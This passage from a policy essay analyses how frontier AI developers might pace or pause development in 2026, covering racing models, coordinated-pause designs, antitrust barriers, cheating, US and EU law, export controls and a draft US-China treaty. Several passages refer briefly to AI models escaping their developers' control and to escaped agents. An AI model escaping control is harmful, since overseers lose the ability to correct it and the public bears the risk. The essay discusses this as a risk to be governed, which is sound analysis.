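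This result is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but it is based on the danger the firms perceive and counts only their own losses. These firms would keep racing at a disaster rate of 4% a year, even though people outside the companies might reasonably object to that risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The 2013 model leads to a different conclusion about information because its teams choose once and can't react, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Firms that can react use the same knowledge to reward restraint and punish cheating. The newer result is more relevant to developers trying to keep an agreement.

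Faster detection can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms for which stopping is permanent, and each suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. Both race until disaster strikes if they have little trust in each other. With more trust, both may stop immediately, but faster detection can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

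### Designs for an agreement

The simplest design is a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to slow down if named rivals do the same. Some promises in Anthropic's policy depend on its competitors' position. In June 2026 the company went further, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

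If two developers each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep the promise and go on racing because each is waiting for the other. They could avoid this with a pledge that takes effect on a fixed date, provided every named company has signed. No company would have to go first, and if one refused to sign, the others would have lost nothing. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter simply asked all AI labs to pause for six months, and no company did.

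Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme called coordinated pausing. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and find ways to contain it. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer that finds a danger can act on it without having to fall behind, which removes some of the pressure Karnofsky felt to conclude that models were safe.

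The scheme works best for dangers that tests can reveal and engineers can soon fix. If the tests are inconclusive, developers will argue about whether a model has failed. If nobody can meet the threshold for resuming, the pause has no end, and each participant will be increasingly tempted to leave. An agreement reduces what developers lose by attempting an unattainable standard, but it doesn't make the standard easier to meet.

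Either design needs someone to check what companies are doing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

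In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that those supervisors are inside banks only because the law requires it, and that banks cooperate because they fear heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies or their investors did, the evaluators wouldn't be independent. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at those companies. Karpf expects the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

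An agreement among rivals might solve part of this problem. A company that has slowed down wants to know whether its competitors are cheating, so it has a reason to insist that their evaluators be good. The companies could pay evaluators from a common fund and let someone else assign them. But the companies may also share an interest in hiding embarrassing incidents from the public, and an evaluator whom the company can remove at any time has little protection. Karpf's objection is therefore more serious for evaluators meant to protect the public than for those who check a company's compliance on behalf of its competitors.

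### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. These include agreements among competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like one. According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because the companies have made no agreement. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest design. Separate contracts with a shared auditor who decides when to pause would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

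The features that make a pause effective, such as promises to notify rivals, submit to inspection and accept penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, because the people most at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not their customers. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and even a friendly federal administration could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

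Courts and regulators also have good reason to be suspicious of these agreements. During a pause, the leading companies could keep selling their current models without paying to develop better ones or worrying that a newcomer would overtake them. Customers might pay more for worse products. An agreement that limited only dangerous research and left prices and sales alone would be easier to justify. Felstead proposes a narrow exception of that kind, and notes that the legal problem would largely disappear if a statute required companies to stop.

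### Cheating and outsiders

Even a lawful agreement can fail if a member cheats. Suppose the payoffs in the first table above arrive every month, and both companies race once one catches the other cheating. The cheater gains 14 a month until it is caught (64 instead of 50) and loses 15 a month afterward (35 instead of 50). In a year-long agreement, the cheater gains overall only if it goes undetected for more than about six months.

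But the calculation assumes that a head start is worthless once others discover it. If a two-month lead could decide who builds the first superintelligent system, cheating might succeed even if it stayed secret for only two months. A fixed end date makes cheating more tempting, because nobody can punish it if it is discovered after the agreement ends.

Some kinds of cheating are also much harder to detect than others. A large training run needs a data center full of chips and the power to run them. Researchers can look for better algorithms with far less hardware, and Kaplan thinks algorithms have been the main source of recent progress. If an agreement limited only large training runs, its members could keep improving their algorithms and then advance very quickly when it ended. Evaluators inside a company would be more likely to notice this research than inspectors who counted chips.

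An agreement also doesn't bind developers who never sign it. Amodei thinks that slowing down for even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead is four to nine months, it's too short for the slowdown he wants.

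Slowing down gains no more time than stopping if developers outside the agreement keep working at full speed. With a seven-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 14 months before Chinese developers caught up. They would do seven months' worth of work in that time, and so gain seven months, the same as from a complete stop. If the slower flow of American ideas and models reduced Chinese progress to three quarters of its usual speed, the half-speed period could last 28 months and gain 14.

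In Gan's model, a common rule that can delay the end of the race by at most 12 months lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. With no limit on the delay, the risk falls to 6%. An agreement among American companies could therefore be worth having and still leave most of the danger in place.

### What the companies accepted in 2026

The employees' statement that Amodei signed was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter first published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The letter did not bind the signatories or their employers.

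Rivals could still learn something about one another from the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the evening of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Elon Musk's company was notably absent. Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger, remarking that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

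On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps. In the first, every frontier company would take in outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which required it to admit evaluators but not to slow down.

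Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. About an hour after it appeared, Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but not the July one, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them promised any specific action. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the plan was a bid to capture regulators or an election-season trick.

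Karpf objected to the plan for a different reason: he thinks Amodei is probably sincere, but that the AI industry shouldn't decide how to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thought that every part of the plan would benefit the company and that the company could revise any part that became inconvenient. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it will accept some inconvenience. But Karpf's point about power doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Companies that agree on a pace base it on the risks and profits that matter to them, and the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe have no say in it.

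The nearest thing to a joint agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended,
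- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

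The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop their models. Gan therefore expects them to race as fast as before, since each would still gain as much by speeding up. Better audits might lead companies to take more care, but when Gan assumes that every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

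## Laws and treaties that bind the less careful too

A company that signed the White House accord can ignore it without breaking the law, but a statute could make every company it covers wait, including those that see no danger.

Suppose a safety standard takes twelve months to meet, and the most careful American developer leads an American rival by three months and a Chinese one by seven. If the careful developer waits while the others work at full speed, the American rival finishes the year nine months ahead. If a law makes both American companies wait, the careful one keeps its three-month lead over its American rival. But the law doesn't reach the Chinese developer, which finishes the year five months ahead of the careful one, so the argument about ceding the frontier then applies to countries instead of companies.

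A law also prevents some of the ways one company's pause helps its rivals. Investors and researchers who dislike waiting can't avoid it by moving to a less careful company in the same country, because that company has to wait too. And if the law makes less careful developers take more precautions, it lowers the risk from their systems (l in the inequality above).

Some laws apply to foreign companies that sell in a country's or bloc's market. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese company that wanted European customers would have to comply, but one that built a system only for the Chinese government would not.

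### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar, became law in December 2025. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI risk, summarized both in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. By his account, the largest companies must publish safety policies, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

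Neither law sets a maximum level of risk. A company could comply by publishing a weak safety policy and following it. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

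SB 53 may also fail to cover some of the models it was written for. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is ten times lower.

European law comes closer to a rigorous standard. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, justifies that choice and adds a safety margin. It may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

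The code therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a rigorous standard would. But each developer writes its own criteria. A developer that can't meet a demanding standard can choose an easier one if it can defend the choice to the EU's AI Office.

The code also lets a developer skip some work, such as hiring independent evaluators, if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that it knows well. A model can't serve as the reference if there is good reason to think its own risks are unacceptable, so a developer can't use a rival's dangerous release to justify its own.

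The code's security rule is looser because it exempts developers from the requirements for protecting a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but one careless company could end the duty for many others by publishing the weights of a very capable model.

### Proposals in the United States

Several American proposals go beyond disclosure. They differ most in what happens when nobody can show whether a system is safe.

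| Proposal (2026) | Main requirement | Would a developer unable to prove safety have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Only if the government judged the model unsafe |
| Mandatory-review bill, September | A safety review of frontier models | It would have to wait for the review; after that, only if reviewers could refuse approval |
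| Sanders–Casar bill, September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Outside evaluations, with federal power to block imminent dangers | No |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Testing, waiting periods and limits tied to safeguards | Probably, if the developer had the burden of proof |

Anthropic's position changed during the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable,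 imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and the companies they assessed could pay them.

Under that test, the government could not block a model in Karnofsky's grey zone. If the evidence were as inconclusive as Anthropic's was about biological risks in 2025, the government could not call the danger imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it.

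Amodei's November essay went much further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, lists his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
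- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The government would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

In a second post, Parekh describes the combined effect as close to a "license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. License applicants usually have to show that they qualify. If Congress wrote the law that way, a developer in the grey zone would have to stop, but it could probably continue if the agency had to prove that its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that process could also give companies more ways to resist an order.

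In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he now prefers limits tied to safeguards because they reward companies for making models safer. Such limits would also favor the company with the best safeguards, and Anthropic presumably expects to be that company. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI also proposed shared limits on capability, but Parekh notes that the essay included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

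Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can stop a bill on the fast track, so these failures don't show how the whole Senate would have voted.

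Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest bill. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A developer could not avoid the pause by arguing that its rivals were worse. Reason magazine objected in November that the list of precursors would make today's AI illegal. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

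States have also turned to the courts. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Unlike a general law, such an order would make OpenAI wait while Anthropic and Google continued.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Critics of the slowdown plan think any American restraint benefits China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or supply the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so requiring owners to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would prohibit open-weight models. Meanwhile, people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months.

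Leavy was writing about the September plan. The principles Amodei published in November cover only developers near the frontier, and most open-weight models are some way behind it. An American company could therefore compete with Qwen without falling under the law, at least until open models became much more capable.

In a 2025 post, Alexander estimates what safety rules would cost. He assumes the United States has ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. If a company spent $25 million on similar work, that would add at most 0.1% to the $25 billion to $75 billion he gives for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the figure to about 1%. He adds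 another 1% for the next round of rules, which would leave the United States with 9.8 times China's computing power.

If a tenfold advantage gives a developer a lead of one to two years, and each doubling of that advantage adds equally to the lead, a 2% increase in cost shortens the lead by only three to six days. Doubling the cost of training would shorten it by about four to seven months.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten disputed the 1%. One pointed out that some campaigners want to cap training runs at the size of the last generation, which would cost more each year as companies bought more chips. Another thought that tracking where chips are would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centers. The same reader cited the EU, which promised that its AI Act would make Europe more competitive. But the act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, long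 after American companies had taken the lead, so they can't have caused most of the gap.

Alexander's estimate is a good argument against the claim that laws like SB 53 will make the US lose the AI race to China. It doesn't apply to a standard that developers can't meet, which would delay them however much money they had. If every American developer had to wait two years for better evidence of safety, they would lose up to two years of progress relative to China, more than their 2026 lead of four to nine months. Alexander accepts that strong enough rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and notes that most people who want a pause want one that binds China.

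In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how bad it would be to fall behind. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would let projects linked to the Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks which capability would be decisive, how large the gap would have to be, and how long it would last. Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones. Bauschard also thinks Amodei is inconsistent in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government.

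Amodei can partly resolve this inconsistency by holding that a Chinese system might escape control or might obey, and that both would be bad. But the more likely escape is, the less it matters which country builds the system first, and the stronger the case for a treaty. Bauschard adds that a large American lead is itself dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

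### Buying time with export controls

A country that wants to wait can also slow its rivals. For example, if a shortage of chips halved the speed of Chinese developers, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months.

Alexander thinks chips matter far more than safety rules. He cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projects that without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add about ten times as much, and if China were allowed to buy advanced American chips, about twice as much. By the conversion above, a fall from ten to two corresponds to eight to seventeen months, compared with a few days for the safety rules. Yet the agency that has to stop the smuggling spends about $50 million a year on chip controls. Alexander complains that some opponents of safety regulation who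 cite China, such as David Sacks, have also worked to loosen these controls.

Amodei makes a similar case. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. He also supports three bills on chips and export controls, Mowshowitz reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

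Export controls can delay a rival only so much. They act slowly, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, and they do less to slow research into better algorithms. Some safety measures would strengthen them. Better protection of weights guards against both spies and rogue AI systems, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Amodei wants to restrict a rival's chip supply and seek a treaty with it at the same time, but the restrictions may make the rival harder to persuade.

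### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI safety in the autumn of 2026, but they have published very little that would bind either government. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomed both steps in a footnote to his November essay.

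Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but didn't describe them. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

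A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which seems more useful after the summer's incidents. But nothing the governments have announced would require a developer in either country to stop, since none of it limits model training, defines "human control" or lets either country inspect the other.

### A treaty that inspectors could check

Researchers at MIRI published a much more demanding draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until it could continue without catastrophic risk. Members would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and monitor runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI systems.

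The treaty relies on chips for verification because advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers and large data centers are hard to hide. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited size, while Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia could reach it in about nine hours. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large sites continuously, because a site like Huawei's could easily reach the prohibited size between annual visits.

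Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold each year, then after two years a permitted run could achieve what once took 36 times as much. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the draft's weakest part, because a few people with ordinary computers can do useful research. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to catch them. It also allows members to act against a country that builds dangerous AI, by force if necessary.

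A treaty like this would address the concern about ceding the frontier better than any national law, because careful and careless developers would stop together. The standard for resuming could be as strict as the members liked. The danger would be a secret project, which would have the frontier to itself if it succeeded. Governments would have to judge whether a small, hidden project was more dangerous than an open race among the largest companies in the world. They would also have to want the treaty, and in 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government had said it wanted to halt development.

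### Whether law follows practice

In Karnofsky's experience, lawmakers are most willing to require what companies already do. SB 53 fits this pattern, because the leading developers had published safety policies before California made them compulsory. On this view, a careful company helps create laws by staying at the frontier and showing that a precaution is practical. Amodei seems to be trying this with the waiting period for new models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one he wants in law.

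This process is slow. Two years passed between Anthropic's first safety policy and the signing of SB 53. A law on waiting periods that took as long would be signed in late 2028, by which time OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree.

A more basic problem is that a law requiring developers to stop can't be modeled on what companies already do. A company can publish a policy or test its models and remain at the frontier, and lawmakers can then make its rivals do the same. But if no company can stop alone without falling behind, lawmakers will have no example to copy and will have to require developers to stop before any of them has done so.

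Critics of the companies think binding regulation will come only when people accept that voluntary safety has failed. Karpf calls the present race among a handful of unregulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and argues that regulation can change what the market rewards. The history of drug regulation gives this view some support. Congress did not require American companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people. Few companies had already been following such a rule. Advocates of a rigorous standard for AI can't be content to wait for a disaster, because they fear that the first one will be irreversible.

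Passing AI regulation may become easier in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Their leader in the House has said it will be a priority. But any bill would need President Trump's signature, and in September he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". Amodei's proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

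A developer could, without giving up any of its lead, say that voluntary safety has failed. It could tell Congress that it can't show its next system is safe, that it will build the system anyway because its rivals will, and that the law should stop them all. Amodei says part of this when he asks for an agency that can block his own company's training. But he also writes that a pause is undesirable and that the right choices can make the risks very small. A legislator who believed him would have good reason to supervise AI companies more closely but much less reason to make them stop.
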